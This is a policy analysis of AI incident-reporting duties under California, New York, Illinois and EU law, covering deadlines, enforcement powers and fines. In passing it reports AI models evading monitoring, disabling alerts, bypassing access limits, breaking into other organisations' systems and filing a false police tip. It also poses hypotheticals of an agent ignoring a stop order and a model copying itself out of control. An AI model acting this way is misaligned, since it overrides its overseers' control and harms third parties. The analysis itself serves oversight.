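The 24 hours begin when the developer discovers the risk, which may be well after it discovers the incident. If a California developer learns ten days into its ordinary 15-day period that a second group of people is in danger, it would have 24 hours from then to report the emergency. The laws do not specify what happens if the developer removes the danger within that time, for example by shutting the model down after three hours. The developer could argue that the incident no longer "poses" a risk. Reporting anyway would be wiser, because the developer may not have contained the problem after all, and the authority may be able to find people whom the developer cannot.

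### Where the emergency report goes

The developer must send the 24-hour report to an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident". A police force would be appropriate for a planned attack, and a health department for a dangerous pathogen. Illinois's emergency management agency might itself qualify, since it responds to emergencies. New York's AI office is part of a financial regulator, so it is a less obvious choice when lives are at risk.

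The purpose of the next words, "and as required by law", is unclear. The better reading is that other laws may determine which authority is the right one and how the developer must contact it. A chemical release, for instance, may have its own emergency line and reporting form. On a narrower reading, the developer has to disclose the incident only if some other law already requires it to tell that authority. But American law imposes few general duties to warn the police of danger, so the 24-hour rule would almost never apply, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make a provision pointless.

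It is also unclear whether a developer that has alerted the police must still report to the state's AI office. In California and New York, the ordinary duty is "subject to" the 24-hour provision. Lawyers normally use that phrase to settle conflicts between two rules, and these rules don't conflict, because a company can call the police today and report to Cal OES next week. But a developer could take the phrase to mean that the emergency report replaces the ordinary one. Under that reading, the offices would never learn of some of the most dangerous incidents unless the police chose to pass them on, and the yearly summaries would leave them out.

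Illinois's Act omits the words "subject to", which strengthens the case for two reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's analysis, advises that the developer must "separately notify" the appropriate authority within 24 hours. Others describe a single report with a shorter deadline. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, another law firm's summary, says the disclosure timeline "moves to 24 hours". In a statement about the bill by their colleague Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois Senate Democrats presented the 72-hour and 24-hour limits as alternatives for reports to the same two offices.

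The Act's wording favours Morrison Foerster's view. It names the emergency management agency and the attorney general as recipients of the 72-hour report but specifies only "an authority" for the 24-hour one. A developer that sent its emergency report only to those two offices might not alert the people able to help, and one that called only the police might miss the 72-hour deadline, so developers should do both in all three states.

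### One incident hour by hour

The following hypothetical case shows how the deadlines work together. It is set in March 2028, when Article 73 will apply to AI systems used to manage workers. A large frontier developer that has signed the EU's code of practice sells an agent that runs warehouses. The agent assigns tasks based on workers' past performance, which makes it a high-risk system, and it has permission to direct robotic forklifts.

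- **Monday 6 March, 08:00.** Monitoring software raises an alert that the agent has ignored an order to stop. Nobody reads it.
- **Monday, 14:00.** An engineer reads the alert and suspects that the agent has removed the speed limits on some forklifts. She does not know of any injury.
- **Monday, 20:00.** A warehouse in Antwerp calls to say that a speeding forklift has crushed a worker's leg and he is in hospital. The engineer checks the logs and sees that the agent removed the limits there and at warehouses in California, New York and Illinois, where the forklifts are still running.
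- **Tuesday 7 March, 10:00.** The company's lawyers begin to review whether this was a loss of control.
- **Thursday 9 March, 10:00.** Investigators confirm the cause, and the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

The table treats a day as 24 hours, although official rules for counting days may extend some deadlines to the end of the last day. The final column shows how much time the company would gain if it persuaded a regulator that the deadline started only with Thursday's confirmation.

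| Duty | Last lawful moment, counting from Monday 20:00 | Last moment if only Thursday's confirmation counts |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour report, all three states | Tuesday 7 March, 20:00 | Friday 10 March, 10:00 |
| New York, ordinary report | Thursday 9 March, 20:00 | Sunday 12 March, 10:00 |
| Illinois, ordinary report | Thursday 9 March, 20:00 | Not available, because reasonable belief is the only test |
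| California, ordinary report | Tuesday 21 March, 20:00 | Friday 24 March, 10:00 |
| Article 73 | Immediately, and by Tuesday 21 March, 20:00 at the latest | Not available, because a reasonable likelihood is enough |
| Code of practice | Tuesday 21 March, 20:00 | Not available, because a reasonable suspicion is enough |

At 14:00 on Monday, the engineer suspects that heavy machines are moving around people at unsafe speeds. No state law requires a report yet, because as far as she knows nobody has been hurt. The emergency duty to report begins six hours later, after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented.

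The lawyers start work with ten hours of the emergency period left, so the company cannot wait for their conclusion before filing the 24-hour report. Discovery should not mean confirmation. If it did, as the final column shows, the company could lawfully wait until Friday to tell the authorities while the forklifts kept running.

If the injured worker dies on Friday 10 March, the EU limit falls from 15 days to 10. If those 10 days run from Monday's call, the report is due by Thursday 16 March. The provider could argue that it became aware of a fatal incident only when it heard of the death, which would give it until 20 March, but reporting by 16 March is safer.

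Article 73 also gives the developer a reason to report well before the deadline. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Freshfields lists replacing components involved and modifying log files among the changes that the draft guidance warns about. The developer could presumably switch the agent off at once, but it would have to contact the authorities before retraining the agent or replacing the faulty part, so it would probably want to contact them within hours.

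### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The invented company learned of its incident on the day it happened, but Anthropic's experience shows that discovery can take much longer. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

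One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a site that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as though it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

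Anthropic detected the submission in late September, according to Hoefer. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about the submission until then. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

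Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, and for most of that time it did not know what its model had done. On the known facts, the state laws did not require a report, because the tip injured nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. Even if the laws had applied, a deadline that starts with discovery would have begun only a week or two before the notice, so Anthropic might well have met a 15-day limit despite the 81-day delay.

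Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic told the State Department only on 8 October about visa applications that one of its models had submitted in May and August. The White House's task force then demanded immediate disclosure and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its statement gave no number of hours and did not specify whether "immediately" means after the event or after its discovery, which in this case were up to five months apart.

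What a company finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins at other organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the break-ins quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records, which missed some transcripts. In August, staff gathering material to share with the research organisation METR came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth break-in, from January.

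Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four break-ins and no others as severe. Without the voluntary work with METR, the company might have discovered the January incident much later. A company that never searched would not have discovered any of the four this way, and no deadline tied to discovery would have started.

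The laws put some pressure on developers to look for incidents. Illinois will require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. California has a similar requirement. But each developer writes its own framework, and neither law sets a minimum for how much or how often it must monitor. The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of the most capable models to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them (Article 55), and providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale.

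### Speed, accuracy and unfinished first reports

The argument for a short deadline is that people may still be in danger. An early report lets an authority warn other companies that use the same model, or order a product off the market. Under the EU Act, national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification, so each day a provider waits can delay their response by a day. Early notice also makes it easier to preserve logs before they are overwritten.

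A longer deadline gives a company time to get the facts right. In the first hours after an incident, the engineers who understand it best also have to contain it. They may blame the wrong model or underestimate how many systems the incident affected, and an authority that acts on their report could warn the wrong people. Anthropic's first count of break-ins was incomplete because the company moved quickly.

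The same episode also shows the drawback of waiting for a complete account. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and the fourth on 9 September. If it had waited to finish its search, the public would have learned of the first three almost six weeks later. The early disclosure was incomplete, but what it included was correct, and the company could add to it.

Article 73(5) of the EU AI Act allows a provider to file an incomplete initial report and supplement it later. The Commission's draft guidance applies this to the two-day limit for critical infrastructure, which covers only irreversible disruption. A provider may not know within two days whether a damaged power substation can be repaired, so under the draft it should file an initial report before it finds out, according to Freshfields.

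The state laws do not mention incomplete reports, but they require so little information that a company can usually file on time. The hardest part of the report is explaining why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, because the company has to commit to a legal conclusion in writing before its investigation is over. It can reduce that risk by separating what it knows from what it suspects, and all three laws allow it to file an amended report when it learns more.

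An honest mistake in the first report should rarely lead to liability under the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the ban does not cover statements a company made in good faith, if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reports on the second day that it believes one model was responsible, and finds on the tenth that it was another, would normally not be liable under the ban.

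The state laws make amendments optional, so a developer that files a three-sentence report after 72 hours can lawfully leave it uncorrected, even if it later learns that the incident was far worse. A short deadline works best with compulsory updates like those in the EU's code, because the authority gets an early warning and receives the full facts later.

California's 15-day deadline is hardest to justify when a model has deceived its developer. The deception may not have harmed anyone yet, so the 24-hour duty often will not apply, even though an early warning could still prevent an injury. A developer may need more than two weeks to understand why its model lied, but it could tell Cal OES on the first day that the model had disabled monitoring.

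## What regulators can do when a developer does not report

A regulator that receives no incident reports cannot tell whether no incident occurred or a developer failed to report one. Under the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, the office that receives reports cannot compel a developer to send a missing one. Each state's attorney general can sue for a fine, but only if the developer is large. The European Commission has had broader powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider without going to court first. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a penalty for a missing report under any of these laws.

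### The four jobs of a fallback power

A *fallback power* is anything the state can use when a required report does not arrive. It may be a demand for information, an order, a fine or a subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. Fallback powers do four jobs:

- finding out that a report is missing
- obtaining the facts
- stopping the danger
- punishing the failure to report

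Suppose a model evades its developer's monitoring software and copies itself to a rented server, and the developer tells nobody. Officials first have to learn that something happened, then get the developer's logs to find the copy, and somebody needs the authority to have the server switched off. A law with heavy fines can still leave officials unable to find the server, because a fine comes last and mainly influences what the next developer does.

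### How the states would learn of a missing report

None of the three state laws requires a developer to confirm regularly that it has had no incidents, so it is normal for regulators to hear nothing from a developer. Officials would usually learn of a missing report from a victim, an outside researcher or one of the developer's own employees.

The quarterly risk summaries from large frontier developers could also help regulators spot an unreported incident. If a summary described a model that had learned to avoid monitoring, an official could ask why the developer had not reported an incident. But the developer writes the summary, and it has to cover only risk assessments, not incidents.

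Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which covers the developer's process for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the audit does not have to cover it. An auditor who tests the response process may still find an incident that the developer never reported. The emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the audit report, but the developer may redact it first.

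### Who can demand the facts

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. That verification is weak for incidents. Cal OES must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not let it order a developer to answer questions, hand over logs or file a missing report. *Trust but Verify* says California still has work to do to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

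New York's reporting section, as published by the State Senate, similarly lets DIGIT receive, review and pass on reports, but not demand them. DIGIT's parent, the Department of Financial Services, can subpoena the financial companies it supervises, but nothing in the reporting section extends that power to AI developers. The Illinois agency cannot demand incident reports either. By contrast, some older reporting laws let the receiving agency ask for a missing report and then subpoena it.

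In the three states, the attorneys general have to rely on general laws that predate frontier AI:

- **California.** The Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas during an investigation, before they have sued anyone. It covers violations of the laws they enforce, so it should cover a suspected breach of SB 53.
- **New York.** The Executive Law lets the attorney general investigate "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business. One missed report may not be repeated illegality, but a failure that lasts for months might be persistent.
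- **Illinois.** The consumer fraud statute supports subpoenas about unfair or deceptive practices. The attorney general would probably have to link the silence to a deception, such as a public assurance that the company's models had caused no serious incidents.

Attorneys general have used such powers against OpenAI several times in 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on 12 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a demand has no legal force by itself. In late August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), whose state had signed a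 joint letter to OpenAI earlier that month, issued a subpoena about the hack. Alabama has no frontier AI reporting law, and its attorney general did not need one to issue the subpoena.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the end of that month, he served an investigative subpoena about incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

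The investigation produced facts that no incident report had made public. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), Bonta said OpenAI told his investigators it knew of 80 cases in which it had lost control of its models and they had reached other organisations' systems. He said the company had not provided the details his office needed to evaluate them. If a company disputes how much a subpoena covers, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce it, so officials can know for weeks that incidents happened without knowing how serious they were.

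### Ordering a developer to stop

The three state laws give no official the power to order a developer to shut down a model, isolate it or fix it. An attorney general who wants such an order must persuade a judge to issue it under another law.

In January 2026 Bonta sent xAI, the developer of the Grok model, a cease and desist letter demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of sexual deepfakes and child abuse material (the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)). Such a letter warns of legal action but, unlike a court order, does not bind the company. In November he sued OpenAI and asked the court to order it to change its practices.

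That lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. In an emergency, a judge may grant a temporary restraining order within days or even hours. But to get one, the attorney general must already know about the danger and have evidence of it, which the missing report would have supplied.

The original text of New York's law let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, for violations of the Act's main duties. The amended penalty section no longer mentions injunctions, so to seek one the attorney general would have to argue that the general law on persistent illegality applies.

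### The state fines

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets limits of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois has the same limits, which only its attorney general can enforce, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

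In all three states the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, so a developer that missed the deadline by an hour should pay far less than the maximum. Victims of an incident cannot sue a developer for failing to report it. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms that the Illinois Act creates no private right of action.

The laws do not specify whether a report that is 100 days late counts as one violation or 100. One is the more natural reading, because the developer has failed to report one incident. But the attorney general could find other violations in the same episode. If a large developer missed the reporting deadline, ignored its own published procedure for handling incidents and then misled the public about catastrophic risk, that would be three violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million in California. It would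 be $7 million in New York and Illinois if the courts treated the second and third violations as "subsequent" even though they arose from the same episode.

These fines are small for the companies concerned. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of it.

New York's legislature first chose much higher limits. The superseded text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026) would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The March 2026 amendment cut both figures by 90% before they took effect. The Illinois House passed a bill with the same reduced limits by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

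After notice and a hearing, the Illinois emergency agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day if its disclosure statement, which identifies its owners and contacts, is missing or false. This is the only kind of penalty the agency can impose itself. The Act contains no daily fine for failing to report that a model out of the developer's control has killed someone.

### Smaller frontier developers

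Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones but face no fine if they fail to report. In Illinois, as in California and New York, the duty applies to "a frontier developer", but the penalty section covers only "a large frontier developer".

The exemption could cover companies with very capable models. A startup might spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model above the 10^26 threshold before it has anything to sell. With revenue close to zero, it would have to report a critical safety incident but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so. Even if its sales then rose above the revenue threshold, it would remain exempt until the following year, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year.

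The size of the fine already depends on severity, and a court could also consider a company's means, so a fine need not ruin a young company, which legislators may have wanted to prevent. A model's danger depends on what it can do and how well its developer controls it, and a startup may have fewer staff watching for trouble.

General law may close part of this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over any "unlawful" business practice, and courts have long allowed such suits to be based on violations of other statutes. The civil penalty of at most $2,500 per violation would hardly matter, but a judge could also order the company to file the report. The company would reply that the legislature deliberately excluded companies like it from SB 53's penalties. Illinois's Act somewhat weakens that argument because it preserves rights and remedies under existing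 law.

### When a federal standard replaces the state's

In California and New York, the switch from the state's reporting rules to a federal standard works in three steps:

1. The state office adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
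2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. The developer then complies with the state reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates state law.

The third step makes the state attorney general a second enforcer of the federal standard. This matters most if the federal standard has no penalties. Voluntary guidance would in effect bind any developer that chose it in place of the state's rules, and the attorney general could act in state court even if federal officials did nothing.

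The fines may not cover every violation. New York's penalty section applies to a large developer that "fails to report an incident as required". If the federal standard required monthly updates after the first report and a large developer stopped sending them, it would violate the state law, but its lawyers could argue that it had reported the incident and owed no fine. A smaller developer that failed to report or stopped sending updates would violate the law but face no fine.

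Officials would also have to notice the breach. New York's office would receive copies of the federal reports. California doesn't require copies, so Cal OES might not know whether a report existed. Illinois doesn't require them either, but it expects a federal standard to require audits that cover incident reporting, which is stricter than the state's own audit rule.

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The law firm suggests that a later federal framework with audits and incident reporting could meet Illinois's conditions.

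### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

In the EU, the Commission receives incident reports about general-purpose models through its AI Office and also enforces the duty to report. It can therefore act on a suspected failure to report without suing or referring the case to a prosecutor.

The AI Office has two formal sources of information besides providers. A panel of independent scientists can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Companies that build products on a model can also complain that its provider has broken the rules. These channels could help expose an incident that customers noticed, but they are unlikely to uncover one that happened entirely inside the provider.

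Once it suspects a problem, the Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91). It must set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model and its source code (Article 92). It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk.

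Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined. An evaluation could take weeks and the Act sets no timetable for these measures, so they suit a persistent weakness in a model better than an attack in progress.

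The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. It also applies to one that ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

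The Commission's power to fine providers began a year after the duty to report, so a provider could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for a failure that ended before August 2026. That argument would be weaker if the report was still missing after that date. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### National authorities' powers over high-risk systems

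National authorities are more likely to learn that a provider has not reported a serious incident, because a deployer must tell them about the incident after telling the provider (Article 26). If a hospital reports that an AI system has injured a patient and the provider reports nothing, the authority can tell that the provider's report is missing. Anyone else who believes a company has broken the Act can also complain to the authority.

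EU product-safety law lets these authorities demand documents and carry out unannounced inspections. The AI Act adds access to training data and, as a last resort, to source code. When a system presents a risk, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of up to 15 working days. If the provider does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises.

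The fine for a missed report is less certain. Article 99 caps fines for breaches of certain listed duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the list doesn't include Article 73, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. A provider without a proper reporting procedure breaks the quality-management rules, which are on the list. But if a provider has a good procedure and fails to follow it once, the penalty depends on each member state's rules. A company that gives an authority misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small businesses, the lower figure in each pair is the limit.

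The penalty rules have applied since August 2025. They will matter for Article 73 only once the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply.

| Job | California, New York and Illinois | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out that a report is missing | Tips and quarterly risk summaries; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Scientific panel's alerts; complaints from companies that build on the model | Reports from deployers; complaints from anyone |
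| Obtaining the facts | Attorney general's subpoena under general law | Information requests and evaluations | Demands for documents, inspections, access to data |
| Stopping the danger | Court order under general law | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Correction, withdrawal, recall or national ban |
| Punishing the failure | Attorney general sues for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | Commission fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | National penalties |

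### Whether a fine would change the decision

A company that thought only about money would compare two amounts. Reporting has a cost, which includes staff time, legal advice and whatever follows from the authority's interest. Silence has an expected cost, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority finds out. The company would report only if reporting was cheaper:

cost of reporting < chance of detection × fine

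The illustrative figures below assume that the authority has a 20% chance of learning of the incident and that, if it does, it learns a year after the deadline. One column uses California's maximum fine of $1 million, and the other uses an invented fine of $100,000 for each day the report is late.

| | Single fine of $1 million | Fine of $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fine if the authority finds out after a year | $1 million | $36.5 million |
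| Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection | $200,000 | $7.3 million |
| Cheaper choice if reporting costs $300,000 | Silence | Reporting |
| Cheaper choice if reporting costs $5 million | Silence | Reporting |
| Chance of detection needed if reporting costs $300,000 | More than 30% | More than 0.8% |
| Chance of detection needed if reporting costs $5 million | No chance is high enough | More than 13.7% |

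If reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million, perhaps by delaying a product, the company would lose less by staying silent and paying a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

Once the deadline has passed, the single fine gives a company a reason to stay silent, while the daily fine gives it a reason to report at once. Suppose a company is ten days late and reporting would cost it $300,000 before any fine. Under the single fine, reporting could cost $1.3 million in total, while continued silence has an expected cost of $200,000. Under the daily fine, reporting would also cost $1.3 million, but silence would have an expected cost of $7.3 million. A state that kept a single fine could reduce the incentive to stay silent by promising lower penalties to companies that report late but voluntarily.

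The chance of detection matters as much as the fine, and it varies greatly between incidents. If an agent breaks into another company, the victim may well find out. At an 80% chance of detection, even California's fine has an expected cost of $800,000, well above the $300,000 cost of a report. If a model deceives its developer entirely inside the company, the chance may be nearer 2%, and the same fine would have an expected cost of only $20,000. State fines are therefore the weakest deterrent for hidden incidents, where officials depend most on the developer to report.

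The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is high enough to matter even without a daily fine. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, a 1% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €6 million. However, the Commission and the courts in the three states would rarely impose their maximum fines for one missed report.

### Reputation and lawsuits

Critics would say this kind of calculation leaves out what companies fear most. A developer caught hiding a serious incident could lose customers and staff and face lawsuits far larger than the statutory fine. If exposure would cost it $50 million on top of a $1 million fine, silence at a 20% chance of detection has an expected cost of $10.2 million, so the company should report even if doing so costs $5 million. The fine accounts for only $200,000 of that expected cost, so the company would have almost as strong an incentive to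 report without it.

The lawsuits against OpenAI support this view. California wants the company to give up any profits from the practices challenged in its suit (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), and that sum could far exceed $1 million. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That claim doesn't depend on any of the AI incident reporting laws, which suggests that a company may be held liable for not reporting even where no such law applies.

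But damage to reputation also depends on someone finding out. At a 2% chance of detection, the expected cost of silence falls to about $1 million, even with the extra $50 million, so the company saves money by hiding an incident that would cost $5 million to report. Reporting can bring bad publicity and lawsuits, although the exemption from open-records laws reduces that risk. A little-known startup has less reputation to lose, and in the three states it faces no fine under the reporting laws.

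As critics argue, a $1 million fine will probably do little to deter the largest developers. That strengthens the case for better ways to discover unreported incidents, because a higher chance of detection makes fines, lawsuits and reputational damage all stronger deterrents. The legal duty can also encourage reporting whatever the size of the fine, because a safety manager who wants to report can point to a statute, and a company's lawyers will be reluctant to advise it to break the law.

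### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce yet, and California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known incident of 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the legislator who wrote SB 53 has said the state should have enacted his earlier, stronger bill.

The public cannot easily tell whether other reports are missing, because incident reports are confidential. According to Boone, OpenAI announced in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That resembles the deception category in the state laws, although OpenAI would have to report the incident only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check whether Cal OES received a report about it.

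On 16 November 2026, Bonta filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco. He accused the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), and of misleading the public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the case rests on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. None of the coverage describes a claim that OpenAI missed a report due under SB 53.

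Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

Unlike SB 53, general law did not require Bonta to prove that any of the 80 incidents was a critical safety incident, and it let him seek a court order and OpenAI's profits as well as money penalties. But he must prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair, deceptive or a public nuisance, which is much harder than showing that the company failed to file a required report.

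In the EU, the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI is the closest any authority has come to enforcing an AI reporting duty. OpenAI did notify the office about Hugging Face, so the dispute is over whether it disclosed enough.

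## Stronger fallback powers in other reporting laws and in pending bills

Some older US reporting laws let the agency that receives reports pursue missing ones itself. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks, the agency may ask a company what happened and then subpoena the information. The road safety agency can seek a fine for every day a crash report is late. Bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would give the Department of Commerce similar powers over AI developers, but none had become law by early December.

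### How CIRCIA deals with a missing report

In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which is aimed at companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance. Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, a company that suffers a serious cyberattack must tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing the attack occurred. CISA may not set an earlier deadline.

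If no report arrives, CISA can respond in stages, which the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* sets out:

1. CISA's director has reason to believe that a company suffered a reportable attack and did not report it. The grounds may be press coverage or anything else the federal government knows.
2. The director asks the company for information to confirm whether the attack happened.
3. If 72 hours pass without an adequate answer, the director may issue a subpoena for the facts that the report should have contained.
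4. If the company defies the subpoena, the director may refer the matter to the US Attorney General, who can sue to enforce it.
5. The court may punish a company that still refuses for contempt.

If a newspaper revealed on a Monday that hackers had shut down a power company's control systems, CISA could question the company that day and subpoena it on Thursday. CISA would not have to prove first that the attack was reportable, because the request and the subpoena are both partly meant to establish that. An office with this power could more easily have handled a case in which a model deceived its developer, because only the developer has the evidence that determines whether the law requires a report.

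All of these steps are optional. Before acting, the director must consider how hard it was for the company to tell whether a reportable attack had occurred, and whether it knew the reporting procedures. The director cannot delegate the power to issue subpoenas. CISA must tell Congress each year how many requests, subpoenas and referrals it made, and publish the numbers of requests and subpoenas so outsiders can see whether it uses its powers.

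The statute sets no fine for failing to report, so a company that misses the deadline and then answers CISA's first request pays nothing. A company that ignores a request or subpoena could face further consequences under the 2024 proposed rules, including exclusion from federal contracts, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A false answer can lead to up to five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism.

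### Better protection for companies that answer in time

What the government may do with the facts depends on how it got them. The U.S. Code protects a report that a company files as the law requires:

- Governments may not use information that they have only from the report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The exception is a regulator that accepts reports to CISA in place of its own.
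- Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to the report.
- The company keeps its legal privilege and its trade-secret protection.
- Nobody can sue the company merely for filing, and neither the report nor documents created solely to prepare it can serve as evidence in court.

This protection does not cover the company's ordinary records, so an injured customer's lawyers can still demand the server logs even if the company described the same events to CISA.

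A company that missed the deadline can still get most of this protection by answering CISA's request, but it loses much of the protection if CISA has to issue a subpoena. If the subpoenaed facts may justify regulatory action or prosecution, CISA's director may give them to the Attorney General or the relevant regulator, who may use them against the company.

CIRCIA therefore gives a company that has missed the reporting deadline a reason to cooperate within 72 hours of being asked, which a single fixed fine like California's does not.

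Until CISA's final implementing rule takes effect, companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA, and CISA has no missing reports to pursue. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule, and moved its target to May 2026. Even on the revised schedule, there has been very little time to test the staged model.

### The standing order on automated-vehicle crashes

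The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since June 2021. It used an existing statute, which lets it order any person to file reports or answer questions. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with "Level 2" assistance, which can steer and brake while a human driver stays in charge. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash was serious enough. The limits are:

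- five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployed
- five days if a tow truck removed a vehicle and the crash involved a self-driving system
- the 15th of the following month for certain less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles, such as those with more than $1,000 of property damage

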